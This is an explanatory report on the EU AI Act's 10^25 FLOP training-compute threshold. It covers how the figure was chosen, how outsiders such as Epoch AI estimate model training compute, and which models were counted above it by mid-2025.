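# AI models trained above 10^25 FLOP and what the EU AI Act requires of their developers

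## What does 10^25 FLOP measure, and why does a law refer to it?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced of these models. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced if the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

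### A quantity of arithmetic

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the number's size. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a negotiating text of 6 December 2023, defined it slightly more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and the adopted Act keeps that wording.

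FLOP is an amount of computation and differs from FLOP per second, a speed, as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The two are easily confused because hardware makers often write "FLOPS" for the speed. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a detailed legal analysis of the political deal on the Act, mistakenly explains the term in a footnote as a measure of processing speed. The Act's threshold concerns only the total, so a modest cluster of chips that runs for a year can reach the same figure as a large one that runs for a month.

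10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic sustained rate for a data-centre AI chip of the mid-2020s, one chip would need 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years, to perform that many operations. Developers divide the work among many chips, and 10,000 of them would finish in 29 days. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, so a single chip would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 and about 8,000 years to reach 10^26.

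### Where the operations go

A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes a vast body of text and predicts each next token. The training software compares each prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Each token requires a few operations per parameter, so the total number of operations grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a pre-training total of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

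Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores from human raters, other models or automatic checks. This stage used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took roughly 1% of its pre-training compute, based on what they call an educated guess about batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that its developer trained to reason at length before answering, they report a post-training share of about 20%. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific review of that name. The Act counts cumulative compute across the stages before deployment, whereas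 a measure of pre-training alone would miss a growing part of the work.

### Why more compute has meant more capable models

A larger model can store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to store. Researchers have found that this benefit is regular enough to forecast. They measure it by the loss, a number that is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. As compute rises, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase removes a similar proportion of the error that training can still remove. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the main public database of AI models and their estimated training compute, plotted 231 language models and found that the larger training runs clearly reached lower losses. Developers have acted on this pattern. The compute used to train notable models grew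 four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, as Erben and colleagues note, and companies have tended to put savings from better algorithms into larger training runs rather than spend less.

Predicting text well is only a proxy for the abilities people care about, however, and compute is a less reliable guide to more specific abilities. The same study describes the correlation between pre-training compute and loss as strong, and the correlation with average performance over many tasks as weak but still useful for forecasting. For any single task, it finds compute an unreliable guide. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which a model once needed around 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Fine-tuning on well-made synthetic data later raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. The small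 models seem less flexible across subjects than large ones, so broad ability still seems to depend on a great deal of pre-training, but a developer can add a particular skill to a pre-trained model with relatively little extra compute.

### Why regulators count it

Compute is only loosely linked to particular abilities, but Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing a legal test on it. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, though the opinions in it are their own.

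Compute tracks capability, in the broad sense just described. A developer also decides how much compute to buy before training begins and knows the total before releasing the model, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Outsiders can, in principle, check the amount used, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many ran and for how long without looking at the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps the burden on companies with large budgets. An earlier question-and-answer document, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), cited an Epoch AI estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

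The case for using compute rests on its combination of advantages. Benchmark scores (results on standard tests) measure ability more directly but arrive late, and a company's revenue or headcount is easy to check but has little to do with what its model can do. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is the best proxy available before deployment, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures danger well. The argument that outsiders can check compute is also weaker in practice, because Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the authority to obtain usage data from cloud companies.

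### The Act's two tiers

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two classes, and a compute figure marks the entrance to each. The figures have different legal weight.

| | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can also generate language, images or video | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Where it stands | Commission guidelines of July 2025, which are not binding | Article 51(2) of the Act |
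| Effect | Indicates that the model is general-purpose | Creates a legal presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | The same, plus model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't tell from this wording whether their models qualify, so the European Commission added a figure of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explains on its question-and-answer page about the guidelines that this is roughly the compute people use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above this figure may still not qualify if it lacks generality, and some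 models below it may qualify. Draft guidelines had set the figure ten times lower, at 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The law itself sets the figure for the upper class. Under the second paragraph of *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law therefore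 relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, and the 10^25 figure supports only the first.

A developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the technology advances, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until it is amended. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a measure that changes certain details of a law without a new law. In the negotiating text of December 2023, the Commission was only "empowered" to do so. Under the final version, it "shall adopt" such acts when they are necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

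Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change Article 51, which contains the 10^25 figure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The official text consolidated on 27 July 2026 still shows Article 51 in its original form.

### How negotiators arrived at the figure

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, because it regulated uses of AI and required little of the companies that supply the underlying models. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of all foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. Member states resisted. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* recounts that after a negotiating session on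 24 October 2023, the Parliament gave up on equally strict rules for every model and moved towards a tiered scheme. By the end of November, the tiered scheme was also in doubt. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, wanted two tiers, while France, Germany and Italy insisted on what Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, reported as "mandatory self-regulation".

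The negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP for the boundary between tiers, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A widely read July 2023 paper on frontier models had given 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off, and a United States executive order of October 2023 used the same number for its reporting rule. The Commission's text of 6 December 2023 used 10^25, in a clause almost identical to the one now in force, and the negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

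The reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He thought the threshold was too high and wanted one ten times lower, at 10^24, which would have covered most of the well-known chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. No experiment had shown that danger begins at 10^25. Erben and colleagues (2025) suggest that the negotiators probably meant to capture models that matched the most advanced ones of the day, in which case the threshold reflects how much compute was used to train the leading models of 2023.

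Hacker had to hedge his list because OpenAI and Google had not published their training compute. The Act now requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, handles their cases. Everyone else relies on estimates, mainly those from Epoch AI.

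## How can outsiders estimate the compute behind a model?

The strongest evidence about a model's training compute is a figure from its developer. Without one, an outsider can calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Many developers keep those details secret too, leaving only indirect clues such as a remark about cost, the model's test scores or the company's computing budget. Epoch AI uses all of these, so its estimates range from near-exact calculations to informed guesses.

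### Figures from the developer

Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported in its announcement of Inflection-2 that training had taken 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI entered that number in its database unchanged. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, and the reported figure is rounded, so outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on even though its developer disclosed the compute.

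Inflection said only that its next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has not published. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of tests and so presumably took at least as much compute.

A reported total also depends on how the developer counted operations. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step, and some sources count this as one operation. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when they state speeds. A total can therefore be off by a factor of two if the report doesn't explain how operations were counted. Reports that include the inputs to their calculations are more useful. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a comparatively small language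 model, gives chip-hours for the main stages of training, the assumed peak speed of the chips and a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the developers calculated to classify their model under the AI Act.

### Parameters and tokens

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it, anyone can estimate the compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

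N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. If the model goes through the same text twice, those tokens count twice. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, credits the approximation to a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter requires for each token. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the layers to find out how to reduce the error. For each parameter it makes two calculations:

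- how the error would change if the input to the layer changed, which the software needs for the layer before it (2 operations)
- how the error would change if the parameter itself changed, which determines the adjustment (2 operations)

The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations, and the two passes together take 6. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, uses the same breakdown.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch's notes in the table *Compute-intensive models*, Meta's paper gives the same total.

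The formula leaves out minor operations, such as rescaling numbers between layers, which Erben and colleagues consider small enough to ignore. It also leaves out the arithmetic a model does to compare tokens with one another, which increases with the length of the text it reads at once. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter, which training no longer adjusts, needs only 4 operations per token.

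Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. For these, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token, rather than the total stored in the model. Some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them, so the other experts do no arithmetic for that token.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model whose parameters anyone can download, shows why the estimate should count only active parameters. DeepSeek says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The technology site The Decoder reports that the model processed 33 trillion tokens in pre-training. The formula gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than thirty times too high.

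By this estimate, pre-training used about 3% less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek then put the model through several kinds of post-training, and if these took even 4% as much compute as pre-training, the total would exceed the threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, the figure was about 20%. V4-Pro's total training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the published parameter and token counts can't prove it. Trinity Large, another open model of 2026, is clearly below the threshold. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, from which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calculates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

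The inputs can themselves be guesses. For Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, Epoch took a figure of 500 billion parameters from an unconfirmed report. It then estimated the number of tokens from a claim that ByteDance had used about a tenth of a 500-terabyte dataset. *Compute-intensive models* gives the result as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither input comes from a published specification, so this estimate is less certain than the one for Llama, even though it is stated just as precisely.

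### Chips, time and speed

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%.

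GPT-4 is the most important case, since negotiators had it in mind when they set the threshold. OpenAI disclosed neither the hardware nor the training time. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published details that they had gathered from many sources, and Epoch relies on second-hand reporting of this kind. Its database lists 25,000 A100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. With the middle value of 95 days, the calculation runs as follows:

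- 25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 2.05 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.05 × 10^11 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed
- 6.4 × 10^25 × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a utilisation of 33%

The last line matches Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so there is a small chance that GPT-4 fell below the threshold.

Utilisation is the hardest input to guess. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) compares reported chip-hours with the number each model would have needed at peak speed. A utilisation of about 27% fitted the data, slightly below Epoch's typical range. The developers of *EngGPT2* measured only about 8% in one stage of training. An outsider who assumed 40% for a run that achieved 27% would overstate the compute by about half.

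The number format also matters. Erben and colleagues explain that halving the number of digits a chip stores for each value typically doubles its peak speed, so a wrong assumption about the format can double or halve the result. For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and training data when it has those details.

Where developers publish enough, outsiders can check one method against the other. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which implies 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia also reported using up to 6,144 of its H100 chips at 41–42% utilisation, but did not report the training time. At that rate, the run would have taken about 84 days, which is plausible for a model of this size but doesn't confirm the estimate.

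Errors in the GPT-4 estimate also affect estimates for other models. Epoch based its figure for Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, partly on company statements that compared the model's compute with GPT-4's. If GPT-4 used less compute than estimated, estimates based on it should fall too.

### Working back from a price

Sometimes a company reveals roughly what a training run cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It based the estimate on the known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider.

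Compute estimates based on spending depend heavily on the assumed price of renting chips. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that renting an H100 generally costs about $2 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The same analysis allowed for prices from $1.50 to $3, which changes the result by a factor of two, and uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further. Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large is only 10% above the threshold, too close to establish that the model crossed it.

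Companies also tend to be vague about costs. Comments from Anthropic, the developer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. It may also be unclear whether a quoted cost includes failed runs and preliminary experiments as well as the final training run.

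### Inferring compute from test scores

For many closed models, Epoch has had none of these details and has worked backwards from benchmark scores, which tend to rise with training compute. Epoch calls the procedure imputation. It works in four steps:

1. Epoch collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows and for those it wants to estimate. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.
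2. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that relates the scores of the known models to their compute. It uses only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because the closed models were probably more efficient too. Less efficient reference models would make the estimates too high.
3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results across all the benchmarks, which limits the effect of one unusual score.

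The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens as scores approach the maximum. In its simplest form,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

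This second equation converts a score into an estimate of compute. When the score is near the top of the curve, small differences in how a developer ran the test can change the estimate considerably. If k is 2, for example, a rise in the score from 50% to 55% corresponds to 1.3 times as much compute, but a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 2.4 times as much.

Epoch checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model of known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and compared the resulting estimate with the true value. It also ran the test with the three Llama 3 models removed together.

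| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
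| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Across all its data, Epoch AI found a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model at 10^24 FLOP from one at 10^26, but not to reliably tell which side of a threshold a nearby model is on. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was below 10^25 FLOP but was estimated to be above it. The same happened with the middle Llama 3 model when Epoch left the whole Llama 3 family out of its data.

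Several of Epoch's imputed estimates are close enough to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for such errors to matter. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and if either estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24. The test may also make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the models that need estimating come from companies that don't publish their details, and the models with known compute come mostly from developers who do.

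Comparing a newer model's scores with those of older models also overestimates its compute, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

### Reasoning models

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores is unreliable for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example. These models use much more compute on each question, which raises their scores but not their training compute. An estimate from a curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore be too high, because it would treat the whole improvement as the result of training.

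Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains for relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques can match a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch describes this as a rough figure that rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. If it is even approximately right, imputation could overstate a reasoning model's compute several times over. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch thinks it very likely used less compute.

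Epoch therefore doesn't impute figures for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assumes that each builds on an ordinary model at least as capable as an earlier one it already places above 10^25 FLOP, so it lists all three as probably above the threshold. Most leading models now reason in this way, so imputation, which once filled the largest gaps in the data, is of little use for new releases.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the parameter counts of closed models from how many facts they can recall, which might help outsiders estimate compute. Reasoning seems to make little difference to the scores. GLM-5, for example, scored 0.737 in its ordinary mode and 0.735 with reasoning on. But a parameter count is only one of the two inputs to the formula, and for a mixture-of-experts model the calculation also needs the share of parameters active for each token.

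### The dispute over GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, doesn't reason at length, so imputation should be most reliable for this model. Epoch imputes 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's descriptions suggest a bigger jump. In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said GPT-4.5 was at the "next order of magnitude". *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of chips to get enough compute. Ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

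These statements are less definite than they sound. When Chen explained how OpenAI chooses version numbers, he spoke of a tenfold improvement in compute together with gains in efficiency, so the tenfold figure may not refer to raw operations alone. Outside estimates of a tenfold increase are also uncertain. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out that they aren't based on any released numbers, and gives an example of how the increase could come from five times the parameters and twice the data.

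The hardware evidence favours the higher range. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and says it knows more about the cluster and duration than about the compute itself. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and 40% utilisation, the low values give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high values give 5.6 × 10^26. The imputed figure is below this range, so it is probably too low. One reason may be that OpenAI emphasised fewer false statements and greater emotional intelligence in GPT-4.5, which general exams only partly measure. The model is above the 10^25 threshold on either estimate, and would still be above it, at 1.3 × 10^25, if the imputed figure were five times too high.

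### Product quality and company resources

Video generators lack the common benchmarks that imputation needs, so Epoch AI compares the quality of their output and considers whether the developer had enough chips. Its reference point is Movie Gen, which Meta reported training with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had ample hardware. Epoch AI therefore concludes that both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but it gives no figure for either.

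The argument assumes that better video took more compute, but the improvement could also have come from better data or a more efficient design. Epoch's treatment of image generators shows why the developer's resources also matter. Recraft V3 was near the top of the image rankings in mid-2025, but Epoch left it off the list because its developer didn't appear to have the resources for a run on this scale. For Sora Turbo, Epoch used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The 10^25 threshold is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, so on that evidence the model is about as likely to have crossed it as not.

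A company's total computing power sets an upper limit on the compute behind any single model, but it is a weak guide to the actual amount because most of it may go to other work. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute at all three.

### How confident Epoch is

Epoch gives many of the entries in its database one of three confidence grades and marks others as "Unknown". The grades represent 90% confidence intervals, as Epoch AI explains in its guide:

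| Grade | Likely error | Typical basis | Range for an estimate of exactly 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times either way | Published details, or one minor assumption such as utilisation | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | Some important details are ambiguous | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | Main inputs are themselves estimates | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

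Each grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain, so a compute estimate can be more certain than its grade suggests. Epoch grades GPT-4 as Speculative, which implies a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but its specific interval for GPT-4's compute is far narrower.

Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses another set of labels, and the two sets don't always agree. The list labels the Doubao-pro estimate "high-precision", apparently because it comes from parameters and tokens, while *Compute-intensive models* grades it Speculative. The Speculative grade is the better guide here, given where the inputs came from.

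Even the best estimates can differ from the legal measure, because Epoch's main compute figure includes pre-training but puts fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas the Act counts both. Adding fine-tuning could push a model that is just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over it.

### Less disclosure and few new methods

Epoch AI's documented methods for estimating compute have changed little. As of May 2026, the latest entry in its *Changelog* dates from July 2025. It extends the documentation to all the models in the database but announces no new method. The data has become more detailed. The copy on DataHub, updated in March 2026, has separate fields for post-training compute, hardware utilisation and the method behind each estimate.

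Much of Epoch AI's new work in 2026, as listed on *AI scaling*, has been about chips, data centres and company spending. In September, Epoch introduced a tool that estimates how much computing power the leading AI companies use. Outsiders can use such data to judge which companies have the resources for a very large training run, but not to work out how much compute went into a particular model.

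Developers have long disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate the compute behind many models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched for models above 10^23 FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. They found 81 with enough information for an estimate and 86 more that might have qualified but lacked confirmed details, and they urged developers to report their compute. Morand and colleagues examined a later version of Epoch's database, in which half of 897 notable models had a compute figure of any kind and only 15% had both the training time and the number of chips.

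The most powerful models have since become harder to assess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. Developers of open models still tend to publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders can often estimate the pre-training compute of a Chinese open model to within a few per cent, while estimates for a closed American model remain uncertain by a factor of several. Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons of the two countries' training compute therefore can't be fully substantiated.

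## Which models have crossed 10^25 FLOP, and how quickly have they appeared?

In its last hand-checked count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Twelve developers made them, including 19 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. No complete count seems to have appeared since. Later evidence adds one model with a published estimate and several others that very probably qualify. A cautious minimum for December 2026 is therefore 34, and the true number is probably much higher.

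### How Epoch searches for candidates

Epoch searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It reviewed the recent releases of seven companies that it knew had enough hardware for a training run above 10^25 FLOP: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly.

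To find models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI first filtered by test scores. It placed the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra at or above the threshold, so it looked for other models that matched the lowest score among the three. The scores came from standard tests such as MMLU and GPQA, and from public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. For Chinese models, Epoch used two China-focused rankings, CompassRank and CompassArena. It also set a lower standard for these models, counting one as a candidate if it beat models just below 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B.

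Epoch treated high-scoring models only as candidates. It then estimated each model's compute or, where it lacked the details, judged whether the model was likely to be above the threshold. It examined the leading video generators one by one. It also checked audio, biology and game-playing models and found none at this scale.

This procedure is thorough for famous companies but less so for others. The filter would miss a model that was trained with 10^25 FLOP but scored badly. Epoch also counts only models that developers have disclosed.

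Epoch counts releases built on the same large model as one model, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B count once. This rule is hard to apply to closed models. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 as two models, although it thinks OpenAI probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the same pre-training run accounts for three entries on the list. Epoch also included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training, so its estimate for that model was preliminary.

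### The 33 models of mid-2025

The figures in brackets are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch judged the models without a figure to be above the threshold but did not estimate their compute.

| Developer | Country | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4), GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora |
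| Google | United States | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6), Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Grok-2 (3.0), Grok-3 (46) |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) |
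| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | 2 | GLM-4 (1.2), GLM-4-Plus (3.6) |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro (2.5) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra (1.1) |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain (1.1) |

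Epoch labels 9 of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. The estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the developers with the most models on the list. None of their 19 models has a high-precision estimate, and all 10 speculative entries are theirs.

Many of the estimates are also close to the threshold. Six of the 25 models with a figure are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If every figure were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch found when it inferred compute from test scores, only 13 of the 25 would still be clearly above the threshold. That adjustment is too large for models such as Nemotron-4, whose parameter and token counts are public, but it shows how much the total depends on a few borderline cases.

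The total could also be too low. Epoch AI named 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Its estimates for some of them have ranges that include the threshold, while for others it had too little information for an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking and its developer's resources. The 22 include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. If all 22 had crossed the threshold, the mid-2025 total would have been 55.

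American companies made 26 of the 33 models, or 79%. Chinese companies made four, Aramco made one, and Mistral AI, the only developer from the European Union, made two. Among models above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold one hundredth as high, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes just over half to the United States and a quarter to China, whose share has been growing. The difference suggests that training became more concentrated in American companies as its cost rose, at least until mid-2025. Epoch's search may exaggerate the difference a little, because six of the seven companies it reviewed most closely are American.

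### From four models to 33 in 18 months

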